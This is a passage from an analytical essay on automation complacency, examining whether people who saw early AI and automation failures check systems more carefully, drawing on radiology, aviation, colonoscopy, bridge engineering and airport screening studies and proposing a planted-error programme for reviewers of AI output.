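Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), argues that courses on medical AI should cover computer-aided detection, and blames its failure partly on how radiologists read images with it. He offers no evidence that radiologists who experienced that failure are more careful now. His proposal assumes that residents can learn from failures they never saw, which is closer to one cohort teaching another than to a cohort effect.

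Unlike the pilots of the 1970s, this generation of radiologists can still take part in a study. A pilot who was 25 in 1975 is now 76, but a radiologist who began reading mammograms in 2000 at age 30 is 56. Clinics adopted the software in different years, and some never did, so researchers could compare radiologists of the same age who had used it for different lengths of time.

### First impressions of current medical AI

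Radiologists who are training now may be forming their own early doubts. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a 2026 survey by Azadeh Elmi and colleagues of 215 breast imaging specialists. About 47 percent had adopted AI for detecting breast cancer. The survey compared the benefits these users reported with those non-users expected.

| Benefit | Non-users who expected it | Users who reported it |
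|---|---:|---:|
| Fewer women recalled for more tests | 59.3% | 34.7% |
| Fewer biopsies | 36.4% | 9.1% |
| Less burnout | 56.0% | 29.4% |

The survey did not question the same people before and after they adopted AI, so users may have become disappointed or may have expected less from the start. The two groups had similar views of AI's effect on patients' outcomes. A tool can fail to reduce recalls without making many errors, so these answers reflect views of its usefulness more than trust in it.

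*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports more explicit complaints about false alarms. It surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with software that flags possible bleeding in the skull. Only 12 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. Half trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it did not, and one respondent wrote, "Please remove AI completely."

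If people accept a program's output only when it matches their own judgment, the program can rarely correct their mistakes. But nobody can tell whether these radiologists were too skeptical without a record of whether the radiologist or the software was right each time they differed. They were also practising radiologists, not trainees, and the researchers did not break down the answers by years of experience.

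Twenty of the 65 radiologists said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, which the cry-wolf account does not predict. This was more common among those who did not specialise in the brain (16 of 42) than among those who did (4 of 23), though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Someone still learning to recognise a bleed may likewise come to doubt herself as much as the software if it often gives false alarms.

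Only four of the 65 admitted to examining a scan less thoroughly after the software found nothing. That may be an underestimate, because even the specialists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment read faster with AI.

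## What happens as failures become rare and experienced operators retire

A radiologist who was 30 in 2000 will be 70 in 2040, and by then few people in her department will remember the early detection software. Staff could become less watchful for two reasons. Better equipment gives everyone fewer failures to see, whatever year they started, which is a period effect. The people who remember frequent failures also leave, but this reduces checking only if they check more than their replacements do, which would be a cohort effect.

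### Fewer failures and fewer people who remember them

Take an operator who uses a system 500 times a year. If it fails once in 10,000 uses, the chance that she sees no failure in her first five years is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^2,500 ≈ 78 percent

Even after 30 years, about 22 percent of operators would have seen no failures. These figures assume that operators notice every failure. If an operator notices only half, the chance of noticing none in five years rises to 88 percent.

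Turnover works more slowly. If 3 percent of an experienced workforce leaves each year at random, the share remaining after *t* years is 0.97^*t*, which falls to half after about 23 years. If the longest-serving always leave first, half are gone after about 17 years and all are gone after about 33.

The two processes would therefore reduce checking at different speeds. For example, a system might fail once in 100 uses, so that each operator sees about five failures a year, until engineers make failures much rarer. Five years later, 86 percent of the staff would still be veterans, but 78 percent of those veterans would have seen no failure since the repair. If operators check because of failures they have seen recently, checking will drop within a few years, and retirement will contribute little to the drop. If they check because of their early experience with the system, checking will decline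 over decades as veterans retire. Nobody seems to have tracked checking for long enough after a repair to find out which happens.

Newcomers who stay long enough also see a failure. In the long run, the share of a workforce that has seen at least one is roughly *f*/(*f* + *d*), where *f* is the number of failures an operator sees per year and *d* is the share of staff who leave each year.

| Staff leaving each year | Time until half the veterans have gone | Long-run share who have seen a failure, at 1 in 1,000 uses | The same share, at 1 in 10,000 uses |
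|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 23 years | 94% | 63% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 83% | 33% |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 63% | 14% |

At an airline or hospital with low turnover, most workers would still have seen the system fail at least once. A workplace that loses 30 percent of its staff each year would lose half its veterans in two years, and only about one in seven of its workers would ever have seen a failure.

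### Watching for something that almost never happens

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people responsible for handling abnormal conditions while taking away the everyday work that prepared them to do so. She also warned that later operators will lack the experience of the first people to supervise an automated plant, who used to run it by hand.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people monitor automation whose reliability stays constant. After about 20 minutes, people using it were substantially worse at detecting failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind. People seem to stop watching a system of constant reliability when they have other work to attend to. This happened within a single experiment, to people with no long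 history of using the system, so it does not depend on a change of generation.

An operator checking for rare failures has much the same job as an airport screener looking for weapons. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first such experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, searchers missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in half the images and 30 percent when they appeared in 1 percent of the images.

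People miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses is at least ten times rarer than most targets in laboratory searches.

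*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation of the effect, in which a searcher has two thresholds, one for how much evidence she needs before she calls something a target and one for how long she looks before she gives up. As targets become rarer, she demands more evidence, but her ability to tell a target from other objects hardly changes.

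Professionals also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. WBUR (2011) reports an experiment in which Wolfe's team slipped test scans into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When they read the same 100 cases in one sitting, half of them with cancer, they missed 12 percent. They knew that every scan in that sitting was part of a test, which may have made them more careful. But Caruso and colleagues review earlier research that also found that radiologists and airport screeners respond to rarity much as novices do.

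Years of experience did not prevent the effect in these studies, which is evidence against relying on veterans to stay alert. The studies did not compare professionals by the failures they had experienced early in their careers, so they leave open whether early failures would prevent it.

Feedback appears to contribute to missed rare events. Caruso and colleagues describe a search for abnormal blood cells in which both experts and novices became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. An operator who repeatedly learns that the system was right may become worse at spotting the exception, even though the feedback is accurate.

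### Losing skill while keeping doubts

A person can distrust a system and still be unable to catch its mistakes. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. All had trained extensively in navigating by radio beacon, but none still practised it without a computer-generated route. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact. Their navigation was much worse, and only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error.

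The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then introduced three instrument faults. Pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases but diagnosed the problem in only 37. When an altimeter lagged, five pilots did not compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. They had noticed the problem, so more suspicion alone might not have helped them.

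These results suggest that veterans could lose some of their advantages long before they retire. Early training had preserved the pilots' hand control but not their ability to keep track of a route. Newcomers might lack both, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots who never mastered manual flying. But the experiment included no such pilots, so it cannot show a cohort effect in skill, let alone in trust.

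Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that following along with the automation keeps skills fresh. With only 16 pilots, the result could also mean that some people are less attentive. In *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight Skills* (Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, 2006), an instructor rated 110 experienced pilots in a simulator with traditional dials. Pilots who were more likely to use automated modes had weaker manual skills and checked their instruments less effectively. Here too the direction of cause is unclear, because automation may have eroded their skills or weaker pilots may have preferred to use it.

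The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study of 19 endoscopists, each with more than 2,000 previous procedures. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI.

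The patients may have differed, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if their skills were unchanged.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

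| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 1,000 previous procedures | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept the underlying skill but looked less carefully because they were used to having help.

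Learning with AI might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better without it than those who trained conventionally. This is close to the comparison a cohort study needs, because it groups people by how they were first trained. But the study included only six endoscopists and measured their skill, not whether they would notice the AI's mistakes.

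### When skipping the check is the right decision

Perhaps none of this is a reason for operators to be more skeptical. People ought to check a system less when it becomes a hundred times more reliable, and a newcomer who rarely checks it may be better calibrated than a veteran who always does.

Let *p* be the probability of a failure, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. A check that always catches the failure replaces that loss with *c*. Checking therefore pays when:

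*pL* > *c*

If a check costs $2 and an uncaught failure costs $5,000, a system that fails once in 100 uses has an expected loss of $50 per use, so everyone should check it. At one failure in 10,000, the expected loss is 50 cents. A veteran who still checks every time will spend $20,000 over 10,000 uses to prevent one $5,000 loss.

Real checks catch only a share *d* of failures, so the expected cost with checking is *c* + (1 − *d*)*pL*, and checking is worthwhile when *dpL* > *c*. At one failure in 10,000, a perfect $2 check is worthwhile if a failure costs more than $20,000. If people catch only 27 percent, as players did with the rarest items in the luggage game, a failure has to cost more than about $74,000. Rarity therefore weakens the case for checking in two ways, because there are fewer failures to find and people are worse at finding them. People also get worse at finding failures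 as their skills fade.

Some of the decline in monitoring still looks like a mistake. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people should look at an automated task in a flight simulation while doing other work. In that simulation, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Yet in data from an earlier experiment, people with steady, highly reliable automation monitored it less effectively, at least part of the time.

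### Where the rule misleads

An operator also has to know *p*, and she may not be able to estimate it from her own experience. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has about an 8 percent chance of getting through 2,500 uses without a failure. An operator who has seen only those 2,500 uses might reasonably conclude that it fails once in 10,000. At the true rate, the expected loss is $5 per use, so she should be making the $2 check.

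Rare but severe errors distort her estimate of *L* in a similar way. If a system's failures usually cost $100 but one in a hundred costs $1 million, the average loss is about $10,100. A veteran who has seen 20 failures has an 82 percent chance of having seen only $100 failures, so she may value checking at about a hundredth of its true worth. Early experience of frequent failures would not protect her from this error. For harm that money cannot compensate, such as a death, an average may be the wrong basis for the decision.

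The rule also assumes that failures are independent, but copies of the same AI model can share a flaw. Suppose 1,000 operators each use a system for five years at the earlier rate of one failure in 10,000 uses. If the failures are independent, about 220 operators will have seen at least one and can warn the others. If every copy fails on the same occasions, there is a 78 percent chance that no operator will have seen a failure.

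Using a second copy to check the first would not help much either. Two copies with identical weaknesses would still fail together once in 10,000 uses, whereas two independent systems would both fail only about once in 100 million. A human check might be worth far more than the person making it realises. If spotting a shared flaw at one site allowed 1,000 sites to stop in time, a check that seems worth 50 cents could be worth up to $500. Operators who considered only their own losses would all skip it.

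Average reliability can also hide the tasks a system does badly. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 familiar tasks and once in 50 unfamiliar ones, and that 1 percent of tasks are unfamiliar. The overall failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If a failure costs $5,000 and a check costs $2, an operator who knows only this average will never check, because the expected loss per task is about $1.50. But the expected loss on an unfamiliar task is $100, and unfamiliar tasks produce two thirds of all failures. A veteran who knows which tasks cause trouble can check only those, as some of the drivers and signallers described earlier seem to do.

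### Did bridge engineers forget?

Bridge engineers, as a profession, may have forgotten where their methods stopped working. In 1977, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker pointed out that major metal bridges had failed at intervals of about 30 years: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and two box-girder bridges in 1970. As Henry Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004), they thought engineers had extended a successful design until some neglected force became important. They also speculated about "a communication gap between one generation of engineer and the next".

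Tacoma Narrows fits this account best. According to the forensic engineer Sean Brady, designers in the 1850s knew that wind could destroy a suspension bridge with a flexible deck, so they stiffened their decks. This worked so well that by the 1900s the danger seemed remote. Later designers gradually removed the stiffening, and the Tacoma deck twisted apart in a 42-mile-per-hour wind. Designers had recent warnings as well as old ones, since other slender bridges had already swayed noticeably.

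The other cases are weaker evidence of forgetting. The Dee Bridge used a fairly new form of iron girder. The inspector who passed it disliked the design but virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. Their record of success was short, and no older generation had learned that the design was unsafe. The 1970 collapses also involved a technology that Firth's *Learning from history* calls relatively new. It had developed rapidly in the 1960s.

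The regular timing is even weaker evidence. Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents, but the pattern rests on five dates. According to Brady, they offered the timing as a point for discussion and did not consider it a serious observation. A broader database of American bridge failures, which Engineers Ireland discusses, has its largest spike in 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri flooded.

Petroski used the cycle to predict a major failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge. No cable-stayed bridge collapsed, but he counted toward his prediction two new footbridges, in Paris and London, that the authorities had closed because they swayed so much. After a road bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover that this "might still be in the range", though Brady reports that he later excluded it because its cause was different. Allowing any year from 1999 to 2007 covers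 almost a third of a 30-year cycle, and counting bridges that did not fall makes the prediction even easier to satisfy.

The bridges do show how a good record can encourage people to use a method outside the conditions in which it succeeded. This can happen within one career, though retirement may make it easier.

### Overseeing models that last six months

With AI, the gap between generations can be much shorter. A person might use an AI agent 5,000 times a year, with a new model every six months that halves the failure rate. If the first model fails once in 100 uses, she will see about 25 failures before its replacement arrives. A colleague of the same age and in the same job who starts three years later will use a model that fails once in 6,400 uses, and he has a 68 percent chance of seeing no failure in his first six months.

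Retirement hardly matters over three years. At 3 percent annual turnover, 91 percent of the people who used the first model would still be there. Growth would reduce their share much faster. If the number of users doubled every year, the original users would make up an eighth of the total by the end, even if none of them left.

Veterans' memories might also be a poor guide to the new model. It could have stopped making the mistakes they learned to look for and started making others, and a person who expects one kind of error can easily overlook another, as in the farm-vehicle experiment. Measured failure rates might not fall if people responded to better models by giving them harder work. To keep its veterans' caution useful, an organisation would need to know which of their doubts still applied after each release.

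Individual users could not work this out alone. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, a person needs about 30,000 uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. That takes six years at 5,000 uses a year, and a model that changes every six months would have changed 12 times by then. A hundred people who recorded failures in one place would cover 250,000 uses of each model and could expect about 25 failures, provided that the failures were independent and somebody noticed them.

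## Whether training can replace experience of failure

An operator whose system fails once in 10,000 uses may work for years without seeing a failure, but an instructor can show her several in an afternoon. If veterans check more carefully because they have seen automation fail, failure-exposure training might give newcomers the same caution. In experiments, this training has helped people with the kind of failure they practised on, but often not with other kinds. The experiments lasted only hours or days, so they cannot establish a cohort effect.

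### A warning compared with a failure

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared hearing about failures with experiencing them. In the experiment, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure they knew.

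In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Eighty percent of the students who had only heard the warning also missed that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. The students who had experienced misses had also checked system readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

The gap had closed by the time the aid missed another fault, which 22 percent of the warned group and 18 percent of the trained group failed to notice. Seeing one failure during the test seems to have helped the warned students as much as training had helped the others. With so few students, two or three people could change these percentages a lot. But if operators behave the same way, newcomers would catch up with veterans after the first failure they both see, though training would still matter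 wherever that failure could kill someone.

The training did not protect the students from a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid raised a correct alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About three quarters of the students acted on it, and the groups barely differed. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. People who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

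Practising on one kind of failure may even leave people vulnerable to another. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation and took a test a week later. During training, the aid was fully reliable for some, missed faults for others, and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned to expect only missed faults and so accepted any diagnosis the aid gave, much as people in the farm-vehicle experiment stopped checking alarms after experiencing only misses. The training also created differences in trust, but these disappeared during the three-hour test.

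### How long one failure matters

Eighty-eight engineering students used a later version of the spacecraft simulator. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start, and all of them received one at the end, after either five or 20 correct diagnoses. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students with no earlier failure | Students with one early failure |
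|---|---:|---:|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, nine of the 44 students who had not seen an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The difference is statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, the groups were almost level. The numbers are too small to show that the protective effect of an early failure wore off, but they give little reason to think it would last for years.

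The effect on checking lasted longer. In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen an early failure looked up 97.4 percent of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent among the others. This gap did not shrink measurably, even though the trust of students who saw the failure slowly recovered after a sharp fall. The older adults in the farm-vehicle experiment also regained trust before they relaxed their checking. A survey of trust could therefore miss a cohort effect that still influences how people work.

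Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Training that makes people open more screens may therefore increase the number of recorded checks without making people much better at catching errors.

### Explaining automation bias

Explanations are easier to provide than staged failures, and their effect depends on what people are told. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students, alone or in pairs, flew a simplified flight simulation. An automated aid announced events and indicated which button to press. It gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. The students could have caught all of these errors by checking their other instruments.

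| What students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---:|
| They could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must verify them | 3.31 |
| What automation bias is, which errors it causes and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of automation bias made a clear difference. Students who received it followed about a third fewer wrong instructions. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce, and neither their training nor working with a partner significantly changed this. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect on either kind of error. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal version, confirms that the training reduced only the errors of following wrong instructions.

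Doubting an automated aid may not be enough to make people check for events it misses. In a companion experiment, Skitka's participants thought the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. They still missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while people working without an aid missed only 0.2. Participants who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, but they may have thought so because they had caught more.

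*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results with students support that conclusion if it means complete prevention, since even the best group followed more than two of the six wrong instructions. But a short explanation reduced these errors by a third, which is a worthwhile improvement.

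Training may be less able to replace experience of failure when the operators are professionals using current AI. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' mammography experiment, a brief video about the pitfalls of medical AI did not significantly change radiologists' errors. Pesapane's proposal to teach radiology residents why early detection software failed could have the same weakness if residents only hear about the failures. They would probably learn more from reading scans that the software gets wrong, including some where it marks nothing.

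The EU's AI Act also relies partly on awareness. Article 14 requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on its output too much, known as automation bias. The article sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch. An organisation could explain automation bias to every reviewer and still not know whether any of them would notice a failure, particularly one that came without a warning.

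These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Putting false threats into real work

Caution can fade after a single course, so many airports keep showing screeners fake threats while they work. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report the threat, the system immediately shows that it was fake, and she examines the bag again without it.

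Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these false threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The target was to insert a false threat into 2.9 percent of bags. Screeners who found more of them also did better in covert tests, in which testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. On average, screeners caught 79 percent of these items. The results imply that a screener at that level would catch about 85 percent if her score on false threats were one standard deviation higher.

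False threats are therefore a useful measure of vigilance. The airport's data cannot show that they also make screeners more vigilant, because no group of screeners worked without them. Screeners found more false threats as the years passed, but they may have been learning to recognize the images. The airport drew on two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced as few as a tenth of them a year.

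*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a benefit. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was. With these extra displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later version with two possible targets, detection rose from 68 to 76 percent.

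The benefit was again narrow. When students had to look for either a T or an O and every extra display contained the same letter, they became no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking suggests this was because students looked earlier at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, but did not examine more of each display. An organisation that plants only familiar mistakes may therefore make its staff better at catching those mistakes but not others.

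The extra displays also raised the share containing a target from 10 to 25 percent. An airport that adds false threats to about 3 percent of bags, or an employer that plants errors at a similar rate, might see a smaller improvement.

### What staged failures cost

Staged failures can look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of false threat images and found visible artefacts in 24 percent of them. A screener who recognises artefacts will score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

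Buser and colleagues warn that the feedback may also mislead screeners who meet threats only through projection. If such a screener reports a knife and the system tells her that it had not projected a threat, she may take the message to mean that the bag is safe, when she should be more worried because the knife may be real. Partly for this reason, they recommend frequent covert tests with real objects.

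Planted errors can also distort trust. If an AI system fails once in 10,000 uses and a manager plants errors in 2 percent of its output, a reviewer who cannot tell planted errors from real ones will think it fails about 200 times as often as it does. She will check more, but her trust will be badly calibrated. The manager can correct this by revealing which errors were planted, although reviewers might then treat every error as a test. The airport data measure detection, not trust, so they don't show how much trust screeners lose when they learn that a threat was staged.

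However, practice with planted errors can make ordinary checks more worthwhile. In the earlier example of a $2 check, a reviewer who caught 27 percent of failures should check only if a failure would cost more than about $74,000. If practice raised her detection rate to 70 percent, the threshold would fall to about $29,000, not counting the cost of the programme.

### Simulator sessions and manual flying

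Airline pilots regularly return to a simulator to practise engine failures and other emergencies that they may never face in flight. Van Paassen (2024) argues that operators will still need simulator training with automation and equipment failures as AI enters the workplace. Simulators allow failures that would be too dangerous to stage in a real aircraft. But sessions are infrequent because each one takes crews away from flying. Pilots also arrive expecting something to go wrong.

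Crews may be especially alert to trouble in a simulator, and expecting it may limit what they take back to the cockpit. Even in a simulator, some pilots in a study by Landman and colleagues continued their approach despite an unexpected ground-proximity warning.

Manual-flying policies address a different problem, the loss of the skill needed to take over. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Hand flying adds to the crew's workload, so airlines usually restrict it to quieter phases of flight and good weather. Practice at steering may not be enough, since navigation was the skill that the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had mostly lost. Hand flying also gives pilots no practice in noticing the autopilot's mistakes, because the autopilot is off.

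An organisation's rules can influence staff who have never seen a failure. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, identifies training, processes and policies as influences on automation bias. Its case study compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system. The two systems also differ in equipment and mission, so the comparison cannot show how much improved training would achieve on its own.

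### Software that responds to trust

Software could also prompt caution when a user seems too trusting, regardless of what failures they have seen. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with online volunteers who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed fictional patients. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI adviser. After each problem, they learned whether the adviser had been right and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10.

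Doctors whose first diagnosis differed from the AI's switched to the AI's wrong answer in 26 percent of cases when their trust was high and in 8 percent when it was lower. But doctors with little trust also rejected 68 percent of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when trust was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of about 0.8 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer, calculated after averaging the decisions made at each level of trust. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so a trust rating would predict what one person does next much less accurately. This may explain why other research finds only a weak link between trust and reliance.

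The researchers then had the adviser give reasons why it might be wrong whenever a user's trust rose above 8. In those cases, users accepted its wrong answers 10 to 23 percent less often, depending on the task. Giving reasons every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. On the science questions, making highly trusting users wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced over-reliance.

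This approach could protect newcomers who have never seen a failure, but it is not ready for most workplaces. It depended on people rating their trust after each decision, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer trust from users' behaviour alone. The doctors' adviser was also wrong in 29 percent of cases. But if a system fails only once in 10,000 uses, high trust is usually justified, and a ten-second pause on every use would add about 28 hours of waiting per failure.

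### A design for one review team

Suppose 24 people each review 1,000 AI outputs a month, such as draft decisions on insurance claims. Their employer could plant errors in 20 (2 percent) of each person's outputs. If a reviewer missed one, the employer would withdraw that output before anyone acted on it. Reviewers would know about the programme but not which outputs had been altered. After they reviewed each altered output, the employer would tell them what the error was.

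Each person should also get 20 outputs that experts have confirmed are correct. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything. At three minutes per review, the 40 test outputs would take each person two hours a month.

The errors should come from a library of several hundred, divided evenly between wrong statements and missing information. The employer should keep one type of error out of the monthly programme and plant a few examples of it twice a year. If detection improves for the practised types but not for this one, reviewers have learned to spot the errors they practise on without becoming more watchful in general.

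An employer could reasonably start with realistic errors that reviewers catch about 80 percent of the time on average. When the average approaches 90 percent, the employer should replace the easiest errors with harder ones, because Buser and colleagues found that scores then distinguish poorly between people. The employer should also keep a fixed set of errors in use throughout, without giving feedback on them, to show whether a change in the team's score comes from the reviewers or from the new errors.

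One month of data is enough to assess the team but not an individual. The team would see 480 planted errors, so a rate of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If nothing had changed, the rate would fall below 76 percent in about one month in 80, so a result that low would justify an investigation.

For individuals, the airport data offer a rough guide. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability *r*, making it *k* times as long gives:

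new reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

At the airport, a screener needed an average of 125 false threats for a reliability of 0.7. A year of planted errors provides 240, which is 1.92 times as many (*k* = 1.92), so the reliability is about 0.82.

| Period | Planted errors per person | Reliability of a person's score | Margin of error at 80% detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One month | 20 | 0.27 | ±18 points |
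| Six months | 120 | 0.69 | ±7 points |
| One year | 240 | 0.82 | ±5 points |

Buser and colleagues recommend that a score have a reliability of at least 0.8 before it has consequences for anyone. Under this design, nobody should have to retrain because of one bad month.

The employer could then compare people by entry year. Suppose 12 reviewers started on an early, error-prone version of the AI and 12 started after it had improved. If reviewers vary as much as the airport's screeners did, the difference between the two groups after a year would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The employer would have a good chance of detecting a 7-point gap but not a 3-point one. Planting more errors would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 12 people in each group. A good chance of detecting a 3-point gap would require about 64 people per group, so the employer would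 need to pool results from several teams.

Reviewers who started earlier would still have more experience, so the employer should compare reviewers at equal tenure, such as in their third year, using the same set of errors and the same archived version of the AI. If offices adopted the improved version at different times, the employer could also compare reviewers who started in the same year but on different versions.

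The programme would also weaken the effect it was measuring, because planted errors give newcomers the experience of failure they lacked. The first month of results would be the least affected. But with only 20 errors per person, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 12 would be about 9 points, and detecting a 3-point gap would take about 190 people in each group.
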